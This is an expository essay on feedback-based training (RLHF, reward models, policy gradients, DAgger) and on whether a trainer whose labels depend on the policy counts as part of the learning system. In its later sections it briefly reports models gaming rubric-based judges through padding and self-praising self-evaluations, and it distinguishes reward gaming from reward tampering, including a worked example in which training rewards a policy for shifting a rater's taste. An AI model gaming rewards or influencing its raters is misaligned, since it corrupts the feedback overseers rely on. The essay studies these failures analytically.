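# Is the trainer part of the learning system when labels depend on the policy being trained?

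## Feedback-based training and the question about the trainer

Feedback-based training is a family of machine learning methods that use judgements of a model's behaviour to change the model. The judge can be a person, a team of paid raters, a program that checks answers, or another model. Developers use these methods to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers had earlier used them on simulated robots and video games.

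Every version of feedback-based training has the same parts. The *input* is what the model responds to, which for a language model is a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. The *output* is what the computer draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different summary each time. The *trainer* is whoever or whatever produces the judgements, and a *label* is one such judgement, which may be a score, a correct answer or a choice between two outputs. The *update rule* is the procedure that uses labels to make small changes to the policy's parameters, the long list of numbers that determines its probabilities.

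The *labelling rule* is the function that maps each item the trainer judges to its label. The rule for a program that marks arithmetic is simple, giving 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, but nobody can write down a human rater's rule.

### Fixed examples and scored attempts

In supervised learning, the trainer finishes writing the examples before the model starts training. For example, people write a good answer to each of a few thousand prompts, and the update rule then raises the probability that the policy assigns to those answers. Training doesn't use the policy's own attempts, so a policy that would have written awful answers trains on the same examples as one that would have written decent ones.

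In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the trainer returns a score (the *reward*), and the update rule makes that output more or less probable. Nobody has to supply the ideal answer, which helps with tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. A rater can see which of two attempts is closer to a backflip without being able to program or perform one.

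In the textbook setting, the reward comes from the environment. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random and, after many trials, learns to switch it on when the room is cold. Training a language model is simpler in that the prompt comes from a dataset, the response does not affect which prompt comes next, and one score usually covers the whole response. But the model's developers have to build the reward, often from people's judgements, while the thermostat's designer takes it as given.

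One formula holds the core of the update rule. After the policy has produced output y for input x and has received reward r, the parameters change by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters and Δθ for the change in them. The policy gives output y probability πθ(y | x) for input x. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the step. The step makes y more probable if the reward r is above the baseline b, and less probable if r is below it. This is the *policy-gradient* update, in the form that Lambert and other textbook writers call REINFORCE.

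The baseline b affects whether a training step makes an output more or less likely. Suppose the policy writes three summaries of one article, and they receive 6, 7 and 8 points. With b = 0, each step makes its summary more likely, and training favours the best one only because its step is the strongest. A common remedy is to compare each output with the average of the others. The summary with 8 points then has a baseline of 6.5 and counts as +1.5, the one with 7 has a baseline of 7 and counts as zero, and the one with 6 has a baseline of 7.5 and counts as −1.5.

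Subtracting a baseline does not change the step that the policy takes on average. The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a push of equal strength for every output, weighted by how often the policy produces it, cancels out:

Σ πθ(y | x) ∇θ log πθ(y | x) = ∇θ Σ πθ(y | x) = ∇θ 1 = 0

This holds as long as b does not depend on the output being compared. The baseline does reduce the noise from one batch of outputs to the next. But r − b is a different kind of quantity from r, because it depends on what the policy usually earns. A reward of 8 is well above the baseline when the policy usually earns 6, but equal to it when the policy usually earns 8.

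(Supervised learning fits the same formula. Put the written answer in place of y and set r − b to 1.)

### On-policy and off-policy data

The formula gives the right step on average only if y comes from the current policy. Such outputs are *on-policy*, and outputs from any other source, such as another model, a human writer or an older version of the same model, are *off-policy*. The *Definitions* appendix to Lambert's *RLHF Book* gives both this strict sense of on-policy and a looser one, common in work on preference data, in which outputs the model produced just before its preference training also count.

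Strictly on-policy training takes a lot of computation because each step changes the policy, so the next step needs a new batch of outputs. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was used in much of the early work on chatbots, reuses each batch for several steps; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. To correct for changes in the policy since the batch was produced, PPO weights each output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. An output whose probability has risen from 10 to 12 per cent gets a weight of 1.2. Once the weight has left a set range around 1 in the direction that training is pushing it, PPO stops pushing, since very large weights can ruin the policy in a single update.

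When the data come from a model less like the one being trained, a problem arises that reweighting does not easily fix. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes this problem for a small model (the student) that learns from the outputs of a large model (the teacher). The student practises in situations the teacher gets into, which may differ from the ones it gets into itself. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the data contain no example of how to continue from there.

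### The steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these methods to goals that only people can judge. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can pay people to score all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the human labels and used its predictions as the reward. Their raters judged less than 1 per cent of what the system did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used it to make InstructGPT, and that version of the method became standard when ChatGPT appeared.

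Ouyang and colleagues first trained a starting model with supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts. RLHF itself follows in three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a rater ranks them or picks the best. Raters compare responses rather than score them because Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data and gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts.

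The second step is to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To connect such numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

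Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73 because, as Lambert points out, only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

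Fitting adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first summary and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The less likely choice therefore produces about four times the loss and changes the scores more.

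The formula assumes that every response has one strength on one scale. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that this rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also implies that raters almost never err when two responses differ widely in strength. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, so they assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which would lower the 0.73 above to 0.71.

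The third step is to train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model doing the scoring. Reward alone is a poor guide here. Ziegler and colleagues tried the method with a program that scores how positive a text is, and noted that a policy free to chase that score would end up writing incoherent text. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

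R is the training reward, r is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is four times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.14. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the *KL penalty*.

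Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for the penalty. In the simplest version of their method, the reward model learns only from the starting model's texts, so its scores may mean little for very different texts. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few favourite outputs. In their experiments on writing style, it did part of the trainer's job, because the raters judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. However, *The Importance of Online Data* emphasizes that the penalty is an average over the policy's own outputs, so computing it requires fresh samples from the policy. Even if the reward model never changes, the penalty term in the reward changes with the policy.

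For this last step, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. About 85 per cent of the time, raters preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model.

Training recipes have since become much more complex. Lambert describes pipelines from 2026 that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Lambert adds that many developers who train models on reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer, have stopped using the KL penalty. Training still follows the same basic loop of output, score and update.

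### The answer key and the coach

The third step can run without the human raters because the reward model replaces them. The policy may change thousands of times before any rater sees another output. Whether the raters' absence matters depends on the kind of judgement they were giving.

A teacher who has written an answer key can hand the marking to an assistant or a machine and get the same marks, because the answer to question 7 is 42 however strong the pupil is and whenever the test is taken. A coach who tells a runner "better than last time" can't be replaced by a list of times and verdicts from before the season, because the verdict depends on the runner's recent times, which training changes. A runner who finishes in 62 seconds earns that remark after a 65 but not after a 60.

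In reinforcement learning theory, as Lambert explains, the same action in the same situation should bring the same reward, but people's preferences drift. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF by the human's continuing role. A person sets the objective and keeps refining it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is specified ahead of time. Drift alone does not make labels depend on the policy, since a rater who gets tired in the afternoon may get tired whatever the policy writes. Labels depend on the policy when the rater's judgements change because the policy has changed. They can also depend on it in other ways, since a policy may determine which outputs are judged, change the judge, or do the judging itself.

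The question is in which of these cases the trainer is part of the learning system, just as the policy and the update rule are. When it is, we also need to know whether learning still has a fixed target and whether it ever converges.

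## Ways a label can depend on the policy

The policy can affect which outputs the trainer judges and how the trainer judges a given output. Separating these two effects gives five cases. In the formulas below, ℓ is a label and L is the labelling rule. As before, x is the input, y is the output and π is the current policy.

### The five cases

With *fixed labels*, every label is on file before training starts:

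D = {(x₁, y₁, ℓ₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ, ℓₙ)}, the same D for every π

An archive of old exam scripts with their marks is a dataset of this kind. So are the answers people wrote for the first stage of InstructGPT, where each answer is itself the label.

With *dependence through sampling*, the policy produces the outputs and the trainer judges each one by a rule that stays the same:

y ~ π(· | x), ℓ = L(x, y)

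A label can depend on the policy only through the policy's output, while the labeling rule stays fixed. For example, a program that marks arithmetic gives the policy a higher mark when it changes its answer from 41 to 42, but the program's rule stays the same. Some researchers treat human trainers the same way. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes TAMER, a method for training agents with live human feedback. TAMER assumes that the person has a fixed function in mind, which gives each action in each situation −1, 0 or +1. A fixed rule can also include chance. A careless rater may give the same answer 6 one day and 7 the next, and the rule is still fixed as long as the odds don't depend on the policy.

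With *dependence through the standard*, the trainer judges an output against what the policy currently does, so the policy appears inside the labelling rule:

y ~ π(· | x), ℓ = L(x, y, π)

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose a particular rule of this form as a model of how people praise and scold. It is the *advantage*:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

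Q is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. V is the total to expect from following the policy from the start. Suppose that three actions are worth 6, 7 and 8. While the policy nearly always takes the action worth 6, the action worth 7 has an advantage of about +1. Once the policy nearly always takes the action worth 8, the same action has an advantage of about −1. (People who trained a virtual dog in the researchers' experiment did change the sign of their feedback in roughly this way.)

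With *dependence through the trainer's state*, the policy's outputs change the trainer, and the changed trainer produces the later labels:

ℓₜ = L(xₜ, yₜ, mₜ), mₜ₊₁ = F(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here t counts the judgements and m is whatever the trainer carries from one judgement to the next, such as memories, tastes or written instructions. The function F describes how an output changes m. For example, a rater who has read several hundred answers full of bullet points may come to expect them, and mark down a plain paragraph that they would have rated well in the first week.

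With *self-generated labels*, the policy or a recent copy of it does the judging:

ℓ = Lπ′(x, y), where π′ is π or a recent copy of π

The subscript means that the rule is to run π′ and use its output. For example, a model might answer a maths question 16 times, and training would then treat the most frequent answer as correct.

These cases overlap in practice because the stronger kinds of dependence usually come with dependence through sampling. For example, a coach who compares a runner with the runner's current form also sees only the races that this runner runs. Here we name each training run after the strongest dependence it contains.

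### What could replace the trainer?

We can tell which case a training run belongs to by finding the simplest replacement for the trainer that would leave the training unchanged. It has to be the simplest because a more complex replacement can always imitate a simpler one. For instance, a process with memory can behave like a fixed function by ignoring its memory.

| Case | Simplest replacement | Why nothing simpler would do |
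|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | A recorded dataset | – |
| Dependence through sampling | A fixed function of the output | The policy produces outputs that the recording lacks |
| Dependence through the standard | A function of output and policy | The same output gets a new label when the policy changes |
| Dependence through the trainer's state | A process with memory | The same output from the same policy gets a different label after a different history |
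| Self-generated labels | The policy itself | The labels change as the policy's own judgement changes |

The replacement has to work for every course the training might take. Otherwise a recording would always pass the test, since anyone could save the labels from a finished run and replay them with the same random numbers. But if the policy drew a different summary on the second day, the saved label would still be for the original one.

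A version of this distinction is standard in the theory of online learning, which studies learners that incur a loss after each decision. The source of the losses is called an adversary because the theory doesn't assume any goodwill. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses all the losses in advance, and an adaptive adversary as one whose choices can depend on the learner's past actions. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) classifies adaptive adversaries by memory. With a memory of size m, the loss depends on the learner's current action and the m before it, so m = 0 is the oblivious case. That case includes any fixed function of the output, and any function that changes on a schedule independent of the learner's actions, such as the judgement of a rater who tires every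 afternoon.

The amount of memory an adversary has affects what a learner can achieve. The usual measure, *regret*, compares the learner's losses with those of the best single action on the same sequence. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that this comparison makes little sense if the adversary adapts, because other actions would have led to other losses. They define *policy regret*, which uses the losses that would have followed if the learner had acted differently throughout. They prove that when the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an adversary with unlimited memory. Such guarantees are possible when the adversary's memory is limited.

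The distinction that needs the most care is whether a label depends only on the output and the current policy or also on the trainer's memory of earlier training. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) draws it for models that change the data they later encounter, such as a navigation system whose advice causes traffic jams. In the basic setting, the environment reacts only to the current model, while in the *stateful* setting it also reacts to what came before. Comparing two training runs that reach the same policy by different routes tests this for a trainer. If the trainer would now label an output identically in both, the label is a function of output and policy; otherwise, the trainer's memory affects the label.

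Human trainers' labels rarely depend only on the current policy or only on its past behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would have to look inside the learner to give exact advantages, whereas real trainers estimate the policy from the behavior they have seen. Their standard therefore always depends partly on memory. If the policy changes slowly compared with the trainer's impression of it, the label is approximately a function of the output and the current policy. This approximation fails when the trainer still marks the policy down for mistakes it no longer makes.

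Self-generated labels can also be written as L(x, y, π), but when a policy marks its own answers, nobody has to add a separate view of what a good answer is. A coach who judges a runner against the runner's current form still supplies a view of what good running looks like, and a function that replaced the coach would need that view built in.

### Why labelling the learner's own attempts can help

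In tasks with many steps, dependence through sampling can repair a weakness of fixed labels. The clearest account comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. To teach a program to steer a racing kart, for example, developers can record a person driving and train the program to predict the person's steering in each situation, or "state". This method, *behaviour cloning*, uses fixed labels. If the program drifts towards the edge of the track, where the person never drove, the recording has no examples of what to do. Thinking Machines described the same weakness in a student model trained on a teacher's outputs.

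Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let each step of the task cost between 0 and 1, and let the learner differ from the expert with probability at most ε per step, on average, in the situations that the expert reaches. Over a task of T steps, the expected total costs J of the learner π and the expert π* then satisfy

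J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would be, so the chance that it ever makes a mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake, it can incur a penalty of at most 1 on each remaining step, or at most T in total. The learner's expected extra penalty is therefore at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With ε = 0.01 it rises to 100, which is useless because no policy can do worse than that.

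Real problems can come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. At test time it has to use its own last prediction, so one error tends to cause another. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

which comes to 4.7 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001. That is about half the bound, because a mistake at a random moment leaves half the task on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps gives 17.7 mistakes, nearly four times as many.

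Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In its simplest form, the expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. In some versions, the expert also drives part of the time in early rounds, because a beginner can get into situations that no later policy will reach.

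In DAgger, the label is π*(s), and the policy affects only which situations s come up. DAgger can keep its old data because the expert's rule never changes. The right way to steer out of a particular skid is the same in round 20 as in round 2, but early verdicts of "better than last time" would be out of date by round 20. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats keeping the old data as part of DAgger's definition, so a method that has a teacher label the student's own attempts but throws away the earlier ones is only DAgger-style.

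For a learner with error rate ε in the situations that *it* reaches, a different bound holds:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps, with an average error probability of ε per step, the extra cost is at most uTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, this bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for copying from recordings. If a wrong action can add up to 5 to the total cost before the expert recovers, the bound is 0.5. But if one wrong turn sends the kart over a cliff and ruins the whole race, u can reach 100, and the bound rises to 10, the same as for copying from recordings.

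This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The two error rates apply to different situations, and a learner's own attempts may include skids and dead ends that are harder to label correctly or to learn from. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's route might have an error rate of 0.01 on its own route, which would raise the second bound from 0.1 to 1.

The formal guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with T but could easily exceed 0.1. It assumes unlimited driving data in every round and a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-curved minimum), which neural networks generally don't have. A version for limited data requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or about 10,000 for T = 100 and u = 1, ignoring constants. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns against treating DAgger's bounds as a guarantee of performance with a finite dataset.

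Later work has narrowed the gap by improving the guarantee for learning from recorded demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the learner's shortfall from the expert in terms of the number of demonstrations, n, rather than a given error rate. If the learner picks whichever of |Π| candidate policies makes the fewest wrong actions, its shortfall on a task of T steps can grow like T² log|Π| / n. The paper shows that the shortfall grows only like T log|Π| / n if training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for language models. With 10,000 demonstrations of a 100-step task and about 22,000 candidate policies (log|Π| = 10), the two expressions equal 10 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The logarithmic losses of the separate steps add up to the logarithmic loss for the whole demonstration, so a good fit limits the chance of ever leaving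 the expert's path.

Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that applies the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert's policy. Under those conditions, labels on the learner's own attempts can't improve the guarantee in general. If the conditions don't hold, error can again grow quadratically. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes simple problems where errors compound again because the model cannot represent the expert.

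The comparison also depends on what the labels cost. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count individual labelled situations instead of whole demonstrations. Their variant of DAgger asks the expert about one situation per round. It has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning if such a label costs well under R/u times as much as a recorded one, where R is the largest possible total reward. With R = 100 and u = 5, that means well under 20 times as much. On several of their simulated movement tasks, each 1,000 steps long, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels.

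Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with coding agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. A large model and a smaller one took turns fixing software, and the large model's share of the turns shrank as training went on. At every turn, the large model also supplied the action it would have taken, and the small model trained on those actions. With 8 billion parameters, the small model solved 29.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, which was 3.6 percentage points more than with the best of the other training methods they compared. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was 3.9 points.

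All of this assumes that the expert still gives good labels in the situations the learner reaches. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this for language-model agents by letting the teacher take over late in a task, where student and teacher disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had. So when such training fails, an incompetent teacher is at most part of the explanation.

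Labelling every situation takes a lot of work, so some methods have the learner ask for help only when a situation is new or risky. In others, a human supervisor decides when to take over. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) models the supervisor's decision as a fixed function of the situation and the agent's proposed action, so this is dependence through sampling. But a real supervisor who has just watched three near misses might take over sooner the fourth time, and the takeovers would then also depend on the trainer's state.

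### Hard examples

Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check the results. They give identical code the same score whichever policy wrote it, so a fixed function of the output can replace the trainer, and the labels depend on the policy through the programs it samples. If the policy trains only on an archive of old programs and their test results, the labels are fixed. If an agent can edit the test files, and its edits survive into later attempts, the tests have a state that the policy changes.

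An exam graded on a curve could belong to several cases, depending on whose scripts set the curve. If last year's candidates set it, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a script with 70 points is always one standard deviation above average, so the label is a fixed function of the output. If the policy's own current answers set the curve, the same 70 points give a label of +1 while the policy averages 60, and −0.5 once it averages 75 with the same spread, so the replacement would need to know the policy. If the examiner instead keeps a running average of everything the policy has written since training began, the replacement needs a memory, because the running average is lower for a policy that reached an average of 75 yesterday than for one that has been there for weeks.

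Sometimes the trainer doesn't grade on a curve, but the update rule adds one. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. As Li and colleagues point out, the learning signal collapses when the attempts are all right or all wrong. A program that passes its tests gets credit if others in the group fail and none if they all pass, although the tests haven't changed. Similarly, a teacher model may score a student's words by how much more probable they are under the teacher than under the student. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.5, the word scores log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 when the student's probability is 0.1, but −0.47 once that has risen to 0.8. In both examples the trainer's label stays the same and the comparison with the policy happens afterwards, in the update, so the classification stays at dependence through sampling.

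Comparisons are harder to classify because it isn't obvious what the trainer is labelling. When a rater compares each answer with one fixed reference answer, the verdict depends only on the new answer. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer of strength 2 beats a reference of strength 1 with probability 0.73, however good the policy becomes. But in the setting that Zhang and colleagues describe, the rater picks the better of two behaviours of the current learner, so an answer's chance of winning depends on the policy. The same answer wins with probability 0.73 against typical outputs of strength 1, but only 0.27 once training has raised the typical output to 3.

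When a rater compares two answers, the type of dependence depends on how training uses the verdict. If the system stores both answers along with the choice, the label belongs to the pair and depends on the policy through sampling. The rater's rule has not changed, because anyone who preferred A to B last month can still prefer A to B today. If the system records only "won" or "lost" next to a single answer, the label belongs to that answer and depends on the policy through the standard, since the result depends on how good the policy was that day.

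The last example is a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached, that staff revise after seeing the model exploit it. Between revisions, the rubric is a fixed function of the output, but training on it can still give poor results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a particular fact. After training, the rubric-based judge preferred the new model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The new answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate.

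Suppose the staff respond by adding a penalty for padding. The trainer now includes the staff as well as the rubric, because their revisions also determine the labels. Any model of the two together needs memory, since the labels depend on the policy's past behavior as well as on the output and the current policy. If the model stops padding its answers, the penalty remains in the rubric, and an unusually long answer scores lower than it would have if the model had never padded.

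Some systems automate the revisions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, which keeps writing negative rules as the policy finds new loopholes. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model rewrite the rubric and consult a log of earlier exploits. The model is instructed to impose a stronger penalty if an exploit recurs.

The reason for the revision also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that He and colleagues saw models write long self-evaluations to fool rubric-based judges, and proposed criteria against them. If a team copies those criteria into its rubric before training starts, the label is still a fixed function of the output. But if the team adds them in week three because its own model has started praising itself, the labels depend on the trainer's state.

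## What it means for the trainer to be part of the learning system

Calling a trainer "part of the learning system" could mean that the update needs the trainer's reaction to the current policy, that the policy changes the trainer, or that training rewards the policy for changing the trainer. One of these claims can be true of a training run while another is false.

### Computational, dynamical and optimised parts

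A trainer is a *computational part* if it supplies a quantity that the update needs and that depends on the current policy. One example is a program that grades each batch of answers on a curve set by the policy's current answers. The update needs these grades, but the program stores nothing between batches.

A trainer is a *dynamical part* if it has a state that the policy changes and that changes later labels. Each training step then changes both the policy's parameters θ and the trainer's state m. The same policy gets different labels from a trainer with a different m, so forecasting the run requires tracking both. The curve-grading program has no m and is only a computational part. A rater whose taste drifts with what they read is a dynamical part, even if they never consider what the policy usually writes. Given the same memories, this rater would give an answer the same label whichever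 policy wrote it.

A trainer is an *optimised part* if training rewards the policy for changing the trainer. Whether it does depends on how the update assigns credit. Suppose a rater gives every plain answer 6 points, and gives a bulleted answer 5 points plus 1 for each bulleted answer they have already read. If each answer gets credit only for its own label, the first bulleted answer earns 5 points and a plain one earns 6, so training steers the policy away from bullets. If each answer instead gets credit for the total over a session of four, training favours bullets, because each bulleted answer raises the scores of later ones. Four plain answers earn 24 points, while four bulleted ones earn 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26. The rater is a dynamical part under both schemes, but an optimised part only under the second.

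The rater's taste can still change when each answer is credited separately. If the policy happens to write two bulleted answers early on, the third earns 7 points and beats a plain one, so training favours bullets even though the first two answers weren't rewarded for their effect on the rater. A developer who sees the policy's style and the rater's taste change together can't tell from this alone whether training selected for influencing the rater.

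*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) draws a related distinction between *reward gaming*, where the agent exploits mistakes in the reward function, and *reward tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. That process includes the feedback people give to a reward model. A policy can game a trainer that never changes, but it can tamper with a rater's feedback only if its outputs can affect the rater or the records.

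The trainer is not part of the learning system in any of these senses if labels are fixed or depend on the policy only through sampling. It is a computational part if labels depend on the policy through the labelling standard. It is a dynamical part if they depend on the policy through the trainer's state, and also an optimised part if the update gives outputs credit for later labels.

### The argument for counting the trainer in

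The case for the computational sense has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the computer can't work out the next update without something, that thing belongs to the learning system.
2. When labels depend on the policy, working out the next update takes the trainer's response to the current policy.
3. So the trainer belongs to the learning system.

Existing algorithms lend this some support. In *actor-critic* methods, a software critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and the learner updates its policy using that estimate. Researchers generally count the critic as part of the learner. COACH, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for human trainers, uses the trainer's feedback in place of the critic's estimate. If the critic is part of the learning system, it would be odd to exclude a person who supplies the same number.

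The trainer also does some of the algorithm's work. Leike and colleagues point out that someone who gives advantages as feedback needs to know roughly how to do the task well. When the trainer judges only results, the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to them, a problem called credit assignment. A trainer who judges how much better each action was than what the policy usually does has already solved that problem, at least approximately.

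### The environment responds too

Premise 1 seems far too broad. A thermostat learning when to switch on the heater can't update without the room, yet nobody says that the thermostat includes the room. The standard textbook account of reinforcement learning treats anything the agent can't change at will as outside the agent. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors are part of its environment. So is the reward, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task. A trainer who gives rewards is therefore also outside the agent.

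The best reply is that this rule sets the boundary of the *agent*, the part that makes decisions. The same textbook account lists the reward signal, along with the policy, among the elements of a reinforcement learning *system*. An agent can also be a small component of a larger machine, such as a program that monitors a robot's battery and for which the rest of the robot is part of the environment. But usage varies, and a diagram in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) has a box for "the agent (learning system)" and puts the human outside it, with feedback channels between the two. If the terms are used that way, the conclusion that the trainer is part of the learning system is false by definition.

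Researchers can also draw the boundary around the agent in different places. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers input-processing steps that can be assigned to either the agent or the environment. Suppose a program shrinks camera images and produces the same output for two different images, one of a situation worth 6 and one of a situation worth 8. If the program belongs to the agent, there are two situations with different values, but if it belongs to the environment, the agent faces a single situation, worth 7 if the two images are equally common. The machine behaves identically either way, yet Jiang notes that the same theoretical analysis can give different guarantees for the two descriptions. Jiang proposes an analysis that gives the same result wherever the boundary is drawn. The three senses of "part" have a similar advantage, since whether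 a rater remembers last week's answers doesn't depend on which side of the boundary the rater is placed.

The room is still an awkward case. The thermostat changes the room's temperature, which affects later rewards, and training rewards the thermostat for changing it. If we replace "trainer" with "room" in the definitions above, the room is both a dynamical and an optimised part, and it is best to accept this.

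Engineers routinely model a controller and the thing it controls as one loop, as with a thermostat and a room. Training with a rater differs because a shift in the rater's taste changes what counts as success, whereas the thermostat's target stays at 20 degrees as the room warms.

We could restore the textbook picture by treating the rater's taste as part of the situation, alongside the prompt, so that the reward is a fixed function of prompt, answer and taste. This is mathematically valid, but an algorithm that maximises long-run reward would then treat the rater's taste as something to shift towards whatever yields the most reward. Describing the system this way can therefore lead a developer to choose an algorithm that optimises the rater's taste, where before it only changed in response to training.

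MacGlashan and colleagues accept that feedback can serve as an ordinary reward if it is stationary and the trainer intends the learner to maximise it, but they warn that trainers then have to avoid leaving loopholes. Earlier researchers who treated human feedback as reward often found that learners repeated unintended cycles of behaviour to collect praise.

### Somebody chose the dataset

Premise 1 has a similar problem with people. No update could happen without the staff who picked the dataset, the people who wrote the answers and the electricity company, so they would all be part of the learning system.

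*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that reinforcement learning is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop method, even when the agent ends up working alone. It divides a project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and finds people at work in all four. During development, people define the problem, the situations the agent can face, the actions it can take and the reward function. During learning, they may give feedback, advice or demonstrations. According to the paper, the usual framing of the field overlooks how much human input a problem contains before the agent takes its first action.

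That is a fair description of a whole project, but it doesn't distinguish an answer key from a coach. Premise 1 can distinguish them if it requires a response to the policy instead of any input at all. If the policy had turned out differently halfway through training, the dataset and the electricity would have been the same, but the coach's remarks would have been different. The premise could then read, "If computing the next update requires something's response to the current policy, and no fixed function of the situation and the output could supply that response, then that thing is part of the learning system." This excludes the room as a computational part, because a given heater setting at a given temperature has the same effect whatever policy chose it.

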